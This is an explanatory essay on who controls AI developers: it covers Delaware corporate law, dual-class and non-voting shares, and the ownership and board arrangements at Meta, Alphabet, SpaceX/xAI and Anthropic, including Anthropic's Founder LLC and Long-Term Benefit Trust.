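# What it means to control an AI developer: ownership, voting power and statutory direction

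## How a company is run, and what there is to control in an AI developer

AI developers are companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Controlling such a company means having the power to decide what it does, including whether it trains a more capable model, who can use that model, and whether the work stops. Several groups have some claim to this power. Investors provide the money, founders in some companies hold most of the votes, directors have the legal authority to manage, executives run daily operations, and governments can prohibit actions and, under a few statutes, require them. Scholars and lawmakers disagree about which of these positions amounts to control, and their disagreement is hard to follow without some knowledge of company law.

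Most of the relevant law is Delaware's. Delaware is a leading US state for incorporation, according to the lawyers' guide *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), and Anthropic is incorporated there. Other states' laws differ in detail, but each has an equivalent of Delaware's central rule about who manages a company, according to Open Casebook, a library of free law textbooks.

### Charter, shares and votes

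Founders create a corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation, or charter, with the state. Under section 102 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the charter must include the company's name, its purpose, and the number and classes of shares it may issue. The stated purpose can simply be to do anything lawful. Founders can add optional terms, such as limits on the directors' powers or a rule that some decisions need more than the ordinary majority. The bylaws rank below the charter and cover things like meetings and officers. Shareholders with votes can change the bylaws, and the charter cannot take that power from them, though it may give directors the same power.

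A share can carry both cash-flow rights and voting rights, which people tend to confuse. Cash-flow rights are a claim on the profits that the board pays out and on the proceeds if the company is sold or wound up. Voting rights let the holder vote on matters that the company puts to its shareholders. Under section 212 of the Delaware Code, each share has one vote unless the charter provides otherwise. Section 151 allows a company to issue classes with full votes, limited votes or none, each with its own rights to dividends. If a company has issued 30 voting shares and 70 non-voting shares, all with the same claim on profits, someone who owns 16 of the voting shares can win any ordinary vote with 16% of the cash-flow rights. Dual-class shares, which are share classes with unequal votes, work on the same principle.

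Anthropic has separated voting power from financial claims on the company more thoroughly than most. In October 2026 it prepared to sell shares to the public for the first time and filed the disclosure document that US law requires, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Class A and Class N shares carry identical rights except over voting and conversion. A Class A share has one vote, and a Class N share has none except where the law requires it. The Class N holders are mostly strategic business partners, so a firm can invest heavily in Anthropic and have almost no say at its meetings. Three other classes give a trust, the founders' company and the employees votes of some kind but no financial claim on the company.

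### The board and the officers

Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code, a company's board of directors, not its shareholders, manages the business or directs those who do, unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* calls this rule a "cardinal precept", citing the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in Aronson v. Lewis (1984), and *The Delaware Way*, on the state's Delaware Corporate Law site, describes it as the statute's central mandate. Directors owe the company and its shareholders duties of loyalty and care. So long as they meet those duties, Delaware's courts defer to their business judgment, so a court is unlikely to help a shareholder who simply thinks a product launch is unwise.

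A board decides by majority vote at a meeting that enough directors attend, and a single director has no general power to give orders. The board leaves daily management to officers, such as the chief executive and the finance chief, who are chosen under section 142 by the board or by a method set out in the bylaws. Officers get their authority from the board. The board can also delegate work to smaller committees. Anthropic's board has a committee for safety and risk, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

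Two details of section 141 matter a good deal for AI. First, it fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and experts. The rule is sensible, since few directors could check a model evaluation themselves, but it means that a board can act properly while knowing only what the officers have told it. Second, the board's authority under section 141(a) is a strong default, but the charter may give some of that authority to someone else. Founders could in principle write a charter that requires the consent of the shareholders or an outside body before any model goes on sale.

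### What shareholders vote on

The main thing to control is the board. Under section 211 the company holds an annual meeting to elect directors, and if the directors fail to call it, any shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order one. By default the candidates with the most votes win. Holders of a majority of the votes can also remove a director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. But if directors serve staggered terms, shareholders normally need cause to remove them. Minority holders also get some protection in companies with cumulative voting, which lets a shareholder put all their votes on one candidate. Where the charter gives one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, only that class votes on removing them without cause. Anthropic's trust holds its power over most of the board this way.

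Beyond elections the list is short. Unless the charter provides otherwise, the powers fall out like this:

| Decision | Who can start it | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Electing directors | Shareholders | No one |
| Changing the bylaws | Shareholders, and the board if the charter allows | No one |
| Changing the charter | The board | Holders of a majority of the votes |
| Merging with another company | The board | Holders of a majority of the votes |
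| Selling substantially all the assets | The board | Holders of a majority of the votes |
| Issuing shares that the charter already authorises | The board | No one |
| Training, releasing or withdrawing a model | The board, or officers acting under it | No one |

Even the decisions that need a shareholder vote have exceptions. Under section 242 of the Delaware Code, the board can change the company's name without a shareholder vote. Under section 251, the surviving company in a merger does not need its shareholders' approval if its charter and existing shares stay the same and it issues new stock equal to no more than 20% of what was outstanding. An AI developer can therefore absorb a start-up for cash or a modest amount of stock without a vote of its own shareholders.

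Nothing in the list concerns models. Shareholders who dislike a release can elect different directors or try to restrict the board with a bylaw. It is unclear how far such a bylaw could go, because it has to be consistent with the rest of the statute, including section 141(a). The closest item on the list is the sale of assets. Under section 271 of the Delaware Code, a company needs a shareholder majority to sell, lease or exchange substantially all its property, and a developer that sold its models and everything around them would presumably need one. Selling access to a model is ordinary business and would not require a shareholder vote.

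### The decisions that matter in an AI developer

A training run is the computation that produces a model. A program adjusts the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers, until the model performs well on its training data and tasks. Someone has to decide whether to start the run, how much computing power to give it, what to train the model to do, and when to stop. They make these choices before anyone knows quite what the model will be able to do, and the run ties up expensive machines for weeks or months.

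The developer later releases the model by offering it through its own app, letting other companies' software use it over the internet, or publishing the weights for anyone to download. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own machines by switching it off, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied.

Deciding who may use a model is separate from deciding whether to sell it. A developer chooses which customers, countries and government agencies it will serve, and which safeguards each of them gets. It also decides what its own staff may do with a model that no customer has seen, and this may be the most important choice. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A veto over public release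 would not stop the company from pursuing that plan.

A model's weights are files that need guarding, because anyone who copies them and has enough hardware can run the model without paying to train it. The company has to decide which employees can access the weights, which data centres hold copies, and how much inconvenience to accept for security. These decisions rarely reach the board in any detail.

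Under section 152 the board decides when to issue new shares and what to accept for them, up to the number that the charter authorises. To issue more, the company generally has to change its charter, which requires a shareholder vote. This is one of the few points at which shareholders vote on the funding of AI. Customers also matter to a company's funding. Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue over the first nine months, though none supplied more than a tenth. Mowshowitz found that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it on hand, which suggests that no single investor or customer could quickly force it to comply by walking away.

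An AI developer depends on its suppliers of computing power, or compute, because it cannot train anything without chips. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic's filing disclosed $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. Mowshowitz put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and thought it would need more. His figure is presumably higher because it counts every kind of commitment, not only leases. New directors of an AI developer would inherit contracts like these, and the bills would give them a reason to keep training and selling models even if they would prefer otherwise.

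### Blocking and bringing about, holding and using

Some of these powers are powers to block a decision, and others are powers to bring one about. The rule for changing a charter shows the difference most clearly. The board must first adopt the change and recommend it, and then holders of a majority of the votes must approve it. Shareholders can reject the board's proposal, but they cannot amend the charter on their own. To make a change the directors oppose, they must first replace the directors. The board may also reserve the right to abandon a change after shareholders have approved it. A class of shareholders whose special rights would suffer votes separately, and can block the change even if all the other holders approve.

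Suppose a safety committee must approve every release. It can keep a model off the market, but it cannot make the company build a safer one, and it cannot stop work on the next model unless training also needs its approval. The power of its veto depends on what happens when the parties cannot agree. If release needs consent, deadlock keeps the model in the laboratory, but a model already on sale stays on sale if withdrawing it needs consent.

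Holding a power is also different from using it. A shareholder with 60% of the votes might not replace a director for ten years. The directors may follow her wishes because they know she could remove them, or they may do as they think best while she is content or not paying attention. The minutes of their meetings would be the same in either case. Anthropic's trust raises the same question. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a guide for investors, explains that the trust can elect and remove most of the directors but does not run daily operations.

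An unused power may also take longer to exercise than it seems. Under section 211 of the Delaware Code, only the board, or people named in the charter or bylaws, can call a special meeting of shareholders. A majority holder without that right may have to wait for the annual meeting if the charter rules out acting by written consent. Before the vote, the developer could finish a training run and make the weights public.

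Four accounts of control differ over what a person must be able to do before a company's decisions count as theirs. On the first, control belongs to whoever holds most of the votes. On the second, it belongs to whoever can choose and remove a majority of the board, with or without most of the votes. On the third, it belongs to whoever has the legal power to give the company orders that it must obey, which a government official may have without owning any shares. On the fourth, it belongs to a superior who sets limits on what a subordinate may do and leaves the subordinate to choose freely within them. All four can apply to the same company at once and identify different people as being in control.

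## Control as voting power

People who equate control with voting power start from the majority holder's power to elect and remove directors. The board can dismiss an officer who defies it, and the majority holder can replace the directors if they defy her. Someone with 51% of the votes in an AI developer can therefore get a model released or withdrawn, if she is willing to keep replacing people until she finds some who agree. Contracts with lenders, customers and large investors may restrict the company, but only on the points they cover. Everything else is up to the board, and so, indirectly, to the voters.

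### What contracts leave open

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, asked why a firm would buy an asset when it could sign a contract with the asset's owner instead. They start from the fact that contracts are incomplete, because the parties cannot foresee every situation and writing terms for the ones they can foresee is expensive. The rights over the asset that the contract spells out are specific rights. The rest are residual control rights, which let their holder decide every use that the contract does not mention. Grossman and Hart define owning an asset as holding its residual control rights.

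Their model has two dates. At the first, two parties, such as an AI developer and the operator of a data centre, sign a contract, and each invests in the relationship. The developer tunes its software to the machines, and the operator fits the building to the developer's work. They cannot write these investments into the contract because a court could not measure them. At the second date, something comes up that the contract does not cover, perhaps a training method that needs the machines arranged differently. The owner of the data centre has the right to decide, but both sides can usually gain by agreeing on the best arrangement, so they bargain and split the gain equally.

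Suppose the best arrangement is worth 100 in total. Without a deal, the owner would get 50 by using the machines as it liked, and the other side would get 10. Agreement adds 40, which they split equally, so the owner gets 70 and the other side 30. In general, if the best plan is worth V and the two sides would get d₁ and d₂ without a deal, the first side gets d₁ + ½(V − d₁ − d₂). Once both sides have invested, the total is the same whoever owns the data centre, but ownership affects how much each side invests, because each can guess at the first date how the bargain will go. A developer that expects 30 will put less work into tuning its software than one that expects 70. Grossman and Hart concluded that the asset should belong to the side whose early investment matters more, and that any choice of owner weakens the other side's reason to invest.

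The theory was developed for physical assets, and applying it to votes extends it. The company owns the assets, and voters can control them only through the board. Votes therefore give indirect residual control, assuming directors do what the voters want, which the law does not strictly require.

The argument fits AI developers fairly well. An investor can fix the price of computing power years ahead, but could hardly list every ability a future model might have and give instructions for each. The directors and officers will have to make those choices as they arise, and on the voting account, whoever can replace them controls the developer.

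### When nobody holds enough votes

Votes give control only to someone who has enough of them. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means showed that large American companies often had no such shareholder. They defined control as the practical power to select the board. Of the 200 largest American companies outside banking, they classed 44%, with 58% of the group's combined wealth, as controlled by their managers, who typically owned very little of them.

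A small shareholder has little to gain from trying to replace a poor board. Suppose a campaign would cost $5 million and add $1 billion to the company's value. A holder of 0.1% who ran it would pay the whole $5 million and gain $1 million, so she does nothing. The sitting directors, however, nominate candidates at the company's expense and collect proxies, which are permissions to vote on a shareholder's behalf. When ownership is widely spread, votes still determine who sits on the board, but the managers control those votes through proxies.

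Outside shareholders in today's AI developers hold larger stakes than most shareholders did in Berle and Means's day, but their stakes are still small compared with a founder's. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, lists two outside holders with more than 5% of a share class. The asset manager BlackRock has 2.8% of the votes, and FMR, the parent of Fidelity, has 2.4%. When the other votes are this dispersed, a founder does not always need a majority. A founder with 42% of the votes wins any ordinary contest in which fewer than 84% of all votes are cast.

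### How much equity a majority takes

Dual-class shares let a founder hold a full majority with far less money at stake. Let a fraction f of the company's shares carry k votes each, and let the rest carry one vote each. The high-vote shares then have kf votes for every 1 − f votes that the others have. Their holders have a majority when

kf > 1 − f, which gives f > 1/(k + 1).

If holders own a fraction f of a company's equity in shares with k votes each, and every other share has one vote, they have kf / (1 + (k − 1)f) of the votes. A founder who owns 13.5% of a company in ten-vote shares therefore has about 61% of the votes. The threshold for a majority is half the equity when k = 1, 1/11 (9.1%) when k = 10, and 1/21 (4.8%) when k = 20.

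Non-voting shares lower the threshold further. If a fraction n of all the shares has no votes, the condition becomes f > (1 − n)/(k + 1). With k = 10 and 45% of the shares non-voting, just over 5% of the equity is enough.

A founder's voting power can also rise without him buying more shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares, 20 of which carry ten votes each and the rest one. The founder and the early investors each hold ten of the high-vote shares, so the founder has 100 of the 280 votes, or 36%. In many companies, a high-vote share becomes an ordinary share when it is sold. If the early investors sell all of theirs, the founder has 100 of 190 votes, or 53%, though he still owns a tenth of the company. Voting power at Facebook, now Meta, became more concentrated in this way as early investors sold (Wang and Binnie, 2026, *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*).

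Unequal voting rights used to be unusual among newly listed companies. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of newly listed American companies had more than one class of stock in 2025, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies in 2025, 15 out of 31 did. Anthropic's Class F share carries 50.1% of general votes but no claim on profits, so majority voting power requires no economic stake.

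### The founders' holdings

Three large AI developers sit inside companies with ten-vote shares.

| Holder | Company | Share of equity | Voting power | Date of voting figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 13.5% | 60.8% | 1 April 2026 |
| Larry Page | Alphabet, which owns Google | At least 3.2% | 27.4% | 6 April 2026 |
| Sergey Brin | Alphabet | About 5.9% | 25.3% | 6 April 2026 |
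| Elon Musk | SpaceX, which owns xAI | About 42% | About 82.3% | After the June 2026 share offering |

The equity figure for Zuckerberg is calculated from the share counts in Meta's proxy statement. It excludes 639,347 ordinary shares owned by the research organisation Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, because he controls their votes but has no financial interest in them. If the shares he sold lost their extra votes, he could sell nearly a third of his holding and still have a majority of the votes.

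Alphabet has three classes of shares. Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares have ten, and Class C shares have none. Class B makes up 6.9% of all shares but has 58.9% of the votes. The voting percentages come from Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), which leaves out the Class C shares. Alphabet's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), lists 5,438 million of them. Brin's equity figure includes the Class C shares in his February filing, which is copied in FinancialReports' *Director's Dealing 2026* (2026). Page's equity figure counts only his Class B shares, so it is a minimum.

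Non-voting shares also let a company raise money without weakening its founders' control. Alphabet (2026) told buyers in a later share offering that Class B shares would carry 58.83% of the votes after the sale, about 0.1 percentage points less than in April.

Musk's case differs because he also has a large financial stake. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reported that in April he held about 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes. The voting figure changed as the terms settled, and just before the offering he held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of the ten-vote Class B, or 85.1% of all votes, according to investingLive (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) projected that he would hold 82.3% of the votes after the offering if the underwriters, the banks selling the shares, bought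 all the extra shares available to them. SpaceX (2026) later announced that they had. His voting power thus fell by less than three percentage points in an offering that SpaceX expected to raise about $75 billion before counting those extra shares.

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026 and accounted for the merger as a deal between companies under common control, because Musk controlled both. An investor who dislikes how xAI trains its models now has to persuade SpaceX's shareholders, and Musk holds most of the votes. SpaceX also supplies compute to Anthropic under a contract worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), so his voting power bears on a competitor of xAI.

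SpaceX's charter adds two protections to the ten-vote Class B shares. Class B holders elect a majority of the board as a separate group, so Musk chooses most of the directors as long as he has most of the Class B votes, even if he holds less than half of all votes. SpaceX also told investors that only a vote of the Class B holders could remove him from the board or from his posts as chief executive and chairman. Lucian Bebchuk, a corporate governance scholar at Harvard Law School, told Wang and Binnie that this is uncommon, because a board can usually remove a chief executive, and a controlling shareholder relies on the power to replace the board. SpaceX's directors apparently cannot remove Musk first and leave him to respond, though governance experts consulted by Wang and Binnie said the full effect would depend on the details of the company's founding documents.

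### Meta's vote on equal votes

On 27 May 2026 Meta's shareholders voted on a proposal to give every share one vote. The proposer, the pension plan of the investment firm NorthStar Asset Management, asked the board to take all practicable steps towards this, perhaps over seven years. The proposal got 26.5% of the votes.

The proposal won easily among outside holders. Meta does not publish results by share class, and its board opposed another proposal that would have required it to. But the outside result can be estimated by assuming that Zuckerberg voted all his shares against the proposal and excluding them. *Meta AGM Results* (2026), a Substack post, estimates 85.2% support this way. That is in line with the proposer's figures for earlier years, which were 88% for 2025, in Meta's proxy statement, and 84% for 2024, in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, an entry in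 the shareholder proposal database of PRI, an investor network. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, also reports majority support among independent holders at Meta, and at Alphabet, where a similar proposal got 31.2% overall.

The motion fails because Zuckerberg votes on it with the shares that it would weaken. Some outside holders did not vote, so his 60.8% of all votes came to roughly 69% of those cast. Even if every outside holder who voted had supported the motion, it would have received about 31%. A majority would not have changed the share rights by itself, because the motion was only a request. Such a change normally requires a charter amendment, and Meta's directors, whom Zuckerberg's votes elect, recommended voting against the motion.

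The other results don't suggest a general revolt by outside shareholders. Without his own shares, Zuckerberg would still have won 79.4% support as a director. John Elkann, who attended about 70% of his meetings, would have had only 44.6%, though he might still have kept his seat, since an unopposed candidate needs very few votes where the default rule for elections applies. A request for a report on the risks of Meta's use of data in AI got 10.2% overall and 32.9% from outside holders, so it would have failed even without Zuckerberg's votes. Across Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, Glass Lewis found that support for proposals about AI averaged 7.6% in 2026, down from 21.4% in 2024. Most outside investors seem to want the power to overrule the founder, but not yet to use it on AI.

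### The argument over founder control

Meta's board defends the structure as a way to focus on the long term. In a company with one vote per share, an investor can buy a few percent and campaign for lower spending, or a rival can make a bid while the share price is low. These pressures matter most for projects that cost a lot now and may not pay off for years, such as training runs and the data centres behind them. The directors also cite studies that found unequal votes do not hold back performance, and they point to their lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, as a counterweight to Zuckerberg.

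Ritter's figures give the defence some support. Since 1980, newly listed technology companies with dual-class shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. But founders can probably insist on extra votes only when investors are very eager to buy, so better companies may be more likely to have dual-class shares. The figures also cover only the first three years after listing, so they don't measure the later performance of Meta, which listed in 2012.

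NorthStar objects that no one can hold a founder to account for his mistakes. Its supporting statement in Meta's proxy lists regulatory fines, a $190 million privacy settlement and a rebuke from Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. The list alone is weak evidence, because companies with equal voting rights also pay fines and NorthStar does not compare the two kinds of company. Its more general point, that outside shareholders cannot remove Zuckerberg, does not depend on the list. Kimmitt has limited power to check Zuckerberg because Zuckerberg can vote him out. Writing after the meeting, Mary Minette of Mercy Investment Services, a Catholic investor, called the 2026 results at Meta an example of a troubling trend in technology companies' governance (Minette, 2026).

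Public pension officials objected to SpaceX's charter before investors could buy its shares. According to Fortune (2026), the Californian fund CalPERS and two New York officials wrote to the company, criticising about half a dozen governance rules based on press reports. All of these rules later appeared in the company's filing.

Grossman and Hart also make a theoretical case against unequal votes in *One Share–One Vote and the Market for Corporate Control* (1988). They consider a rival who would run a company worse but would enjoy running it. Suppose the company is worth $100 million now and would be worth $80 million under him, and he values being in charge at $5 million. With equal votes, he has to buy half the shares, paying at least $50 million for a stake that will be worth $40 million. He would lose $10 million to gain $5 million, so he stays away. If a class with a tenth of the cash-flow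 rights holds all the votes, he can buy that class for about $10 million. He loses $2 million and gains $5 million, so the takeover goes ahead and the remaining shareholders are worse off.

The same reasoning applies to a founder who already has the votes. If Zuckerberg approves a project that destroys $1 billion of Meta's value, he bears about $135 million of the loss. Musk would bear about $420 million of a similar loss at SpaceX, so on this argument his incentives are closer to those of his shareholders, even though he controls a larger share of the votes. Neither figure includes harm to people who own no shares. A founder with a majority of the votes could delay a dangerous model when investors object, or rush it out when his directors do.

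Meta's loss of $214 billion in market value in October 2025 shows why the two sides rarely persuade each other. NorthStar attributes the loss to alarm over uncontrolled spending on AI and lists it as a failure of governance. A defender would say that founder control exists to resist this kind of pressure. Who is right depends mainly on whether the spending pays off, which no one knows yet.

The seven-year phase-out that NorthStar suggested and the Council of Institutional Investors recommends looks like the most sensible compromise. It would protect a founder during the early years, when Ritter's figures for dual-class companies look good. After that, he would have to win votes like anyone else. For Meta, a phase-out starting now would end about twenty-one years after it listed.

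### Between meetings

Votes have much less effect on day-to-day decisions. At their one ordinary meeting in 2026, Meta's shareholders could vote on twelve directors, an auditor and ten requests. No training run or release was on the ballot, and no item would have required the company to change a model. Zuckerberg decides such things as chief executive, and his votes matter mainly because they keep him in that job. An outside investor who objects between meetings can write to the board or sell their shares.

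Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have voting power over a company that someone else runs. They sit on the board and take a salary of $1 a year, while Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Alphabet and Google. They could probably replace him by replacing directors, but they would have to know enough about his decisions to want to. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which often goes to whoever has the information.

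Larry Page and Sergey Brin would have to vote together to control Alphabet, because neither has a majority alone. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require a director to win a majority of the voting power present at the meeting. If the two disagreed about whether to release a model, each would need close to half of the remaining votes to win a contest for the board. Until the next shareholder meeting, chief executive Sundar Pichai could continue doing whatever the existing directors allowed.

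## Control as the right to choose the board

A majority of the votes gives control mainly because it elects the directors, but a charter can separate the right to elect directors from the other voting rights. One class of shares may elect most of the board while another has most of the votes on everything else. Whoever holds the first class could lose an ordinary shareholder vote and may have no money in the company. People who define control as choosing the board say this holder still has it, because the directors and the officers under them decide whether to train or release a model. Berle and Means defined control in much the same way.

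Under section 1159 of Britain's Companies Act 2006, a company is a subsidiary of another company that either holds a majority of its voting rights, or holds shares in it and has the right to appoint or remove a majority of its directors. In most corporate groups, both tests lead to the same parent. If British law applied to Anthropic, they would lead to different bodies, because the founders' company has a majority of the general votes, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, has the right to choose most of the board.

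### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million Class A shares at $83 each, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside it, as Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reported from the final prospectus. Everything they bought was Class N stock. The full set of classes looks like this:

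| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes, the same as Class A |
| F | Founder LLC, the company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
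| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Much of the investment in Anthropic is in nonvoting Class N shares. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares make up 34% of Class N, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026), and 14.6% of all the stock outstanding after the offering, according to Zinner. Together, these figures imply that Class N is about 43% of the company's shares. Amazon owns more stock than the seven founders combined, who have about 1.68 billion shares. Amazon's shares would gain votes only if it sold them, because Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them.

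### What the founders' share can do

The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. Its weight changes with the number of Class A shares so that it always comes to 50.1%, as Libnanews' *Antropico*, an Italian-language account of the final prospectus, explains. If the Class A holders have A votes between them, the Class F share has

F = (0.501 / 0.499) × A ≈ 1.004 × A.

With roughly 7.5 billion Class A shares outstanding, the founders' single share carries a little over 7.5 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, that share would immediately gain about a billion votes. Zuckerberg's shares at Meta carry a fixed ten votes each, so his percentage of the vote falls whenever the company issues new voting stock that he does not buy.

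The founders also own Class A shares personally. After the offering, each has about 3.2% of Class A, which carries 49.9% of the general votes, so each has about 1.6% of the total vote, a figure Financial Express also gives. Together, the seven founders' Class A shares carry about 11% of the vote, and the Class F share brings their total to about 61%. They own roughly 13% of the outstanding stock. Zuckerberg's voting power and ownership are very close to these figures, though at Anthropic seven people share them.

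The founders reach 61% only if they all agree, because they may vote their personal shares as they like. But a majority of the founders decides how Founder LLC votes the Class F share, and each has one vote whatever the size of their stake. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven are therefore enough. Four founders who agree have 50.1% through Class F and another 6.4% of their own, so they win any ordinary vote even if the other three founders and every outside investor oppose them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has one of the seven votes. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member of the LLC, so he has no vote there.

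Libnanews adds that some decisions inside Founder LLC need more than a simple majority. It also reports that if the members cannot reach a majority, the Class F vote generally splits in the same proportions as the Class A votes cast, provided enough Class A holders take part. Public investors therefore decide the outcome only when the founders are deadlocked. For example, if six founders split three to three on a shareholder proposal and Class A holders support it 60 to 40, Class F also splits 60 to 40 and the proposal passes.

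The founders' combined share of the votes could fall somewhat. If Amazon, Google and the other partners sold all their Class N stock to unaffiliated buyers, Class A would grow to about 13 billion shares, and each founder's personal share of the votes would fall from 1.6% to about 0.9%. Together they would still have more than 56%, because Class F would not shrink. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that Anthropic described the founders to investors as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and warned that this arrangement could lead to decisions that hurt the value of investors' shares.

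### How the trust gets its majority

On the voting account, the founders control Anthropic, but their 50.1% of the general vote lets them choose only three of its seven directors. The trust chooses the other four, and the Class F share has no vote on them. The founders could not get round this by adding seats, because under the charter the trust's directors make up a majority of the authorised board.

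The trust acquired this power in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that the trust could elect one of five directors when Anthropic set it up in 2023, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached certain fundraising milestones. Its share also entitled it to advance notice of some important board decisions. According to Zinner, it gained the right to elect four of seven directors in February 2026.

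Suppose the trustees want Anthropic to withdraw a model. They cannot order the company to do it, and they cannot dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. They can ask the four directors they chose to act and, if those directors refuse, replace some or all of them. Four of the seven directors can then instruct the officers or replace the chief executive. The founders could not block this with their shares, because there is no general shareholder vote.

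A merger or a change to the charter needs approval from both the board and the shareholders, so the founders and the trust's directors can each block one, but neither can bring one about alone. Training runs and releases need only the board's approval, so under the appointment account the trust clearly has the final say on them, if it wants it.

Two details weaken that answer. Zinner reports that one of the trust's four seats needs a further approval before anyone can fill it, and a majority of the seats is not a majority of the directors while one of the trust's seats is empty. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, the trust's directors in early October 2026, before the listing, were the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and the fourth seat was vacant. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, his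 sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred shareholders had elected. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie, so Dario Amodei and the two others could have carried a decision against all three of the trust's directors. The trustees can therefore lose control by not filling their seats.

The kind of people the trustees pick also matters. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Its directors have run large companies and served in government, and none of the three named above is known for work on the dangers of AI. They might be better at noticing that a chief executive is concealing losses than that a model evaluation has missed something. Directors with a background in AI safety would make different decisions about models, even though the trust's power over the board would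 be the same.

### Whether the founders and employees can overrule the trust

Well before Anthropic listed, critics asked whether anyone could override the trust. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The worry had a basis, since Anthropic's own *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described provisions under which large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, with the required majority rising as the trust gained power. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) still described an investors' "kill switch".

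Anthropic's charter before the listing does not make clear how this could be done. loops found no clause in it that let other shareholders override the trust. The charter allowed the Class T share to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's own consent and supermajorities of several other classes. loops concluded that the mechanism for ending the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

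Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing, which describes the new share structure, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Nobody could do this by an ordinary shareholder vote. The trust is the only holder of Class T, so it could block any charter amendment that would harm that class's special rights. A merger can also replace a charter, and by default the law gives a class no separate vote on it, but the board has to initiate a merger and the trust chooses most of the board. The founders' 50.1% is therefore not enough on its own, and adding the employees' votes would not help unless Anthropic had already written a special procedure into the charter or the trust agreement.

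There are some signs that it has. Libnanews reports that the Class T rights have their own conditions for amendment, though it does not set them out. Anthropic also created Class E for employees, gave it no claim on profits and limited it to a few matters. It probably did so because it wanted its staff's consent on a few constitutional questions, and the trust's rights would be an obvious one. Mowshowitz's claim is plausible on this evidence, but it is about the founders and staff acting together, since neither group could remove the trust's rights without the other.

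How much this weakens the trust depends on the majority that Class E would need. If a bare majority of employees' votes were enough, the founders, who run the company and hired many of these people, might get it quickly. If it took 85%, a few hundred worried researchers might be able to save the trust. Employees also tend to own stock, so they would lose money if the trust's directors held back a profitable model. They might well side with the founders in such a dispute, though some presumably joined Anthropic because of its views on safety.

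If Mowshowitz is right, the listing also changed who could overrule the trust. Previously, large supermajorities of stockholders could do so, which gave the power largely to investors. Under the new arrangement, people who work at the company would hold it. An outside investor who thinks the trust is too cautious could not remove it unless the founders agreed.

### After the founders leave

The founders' majority can end. Libnanews reports that a transition begins if only three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. After another 450 days, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Other events, including the dissolution of Founder LLC, can end the arrangement.

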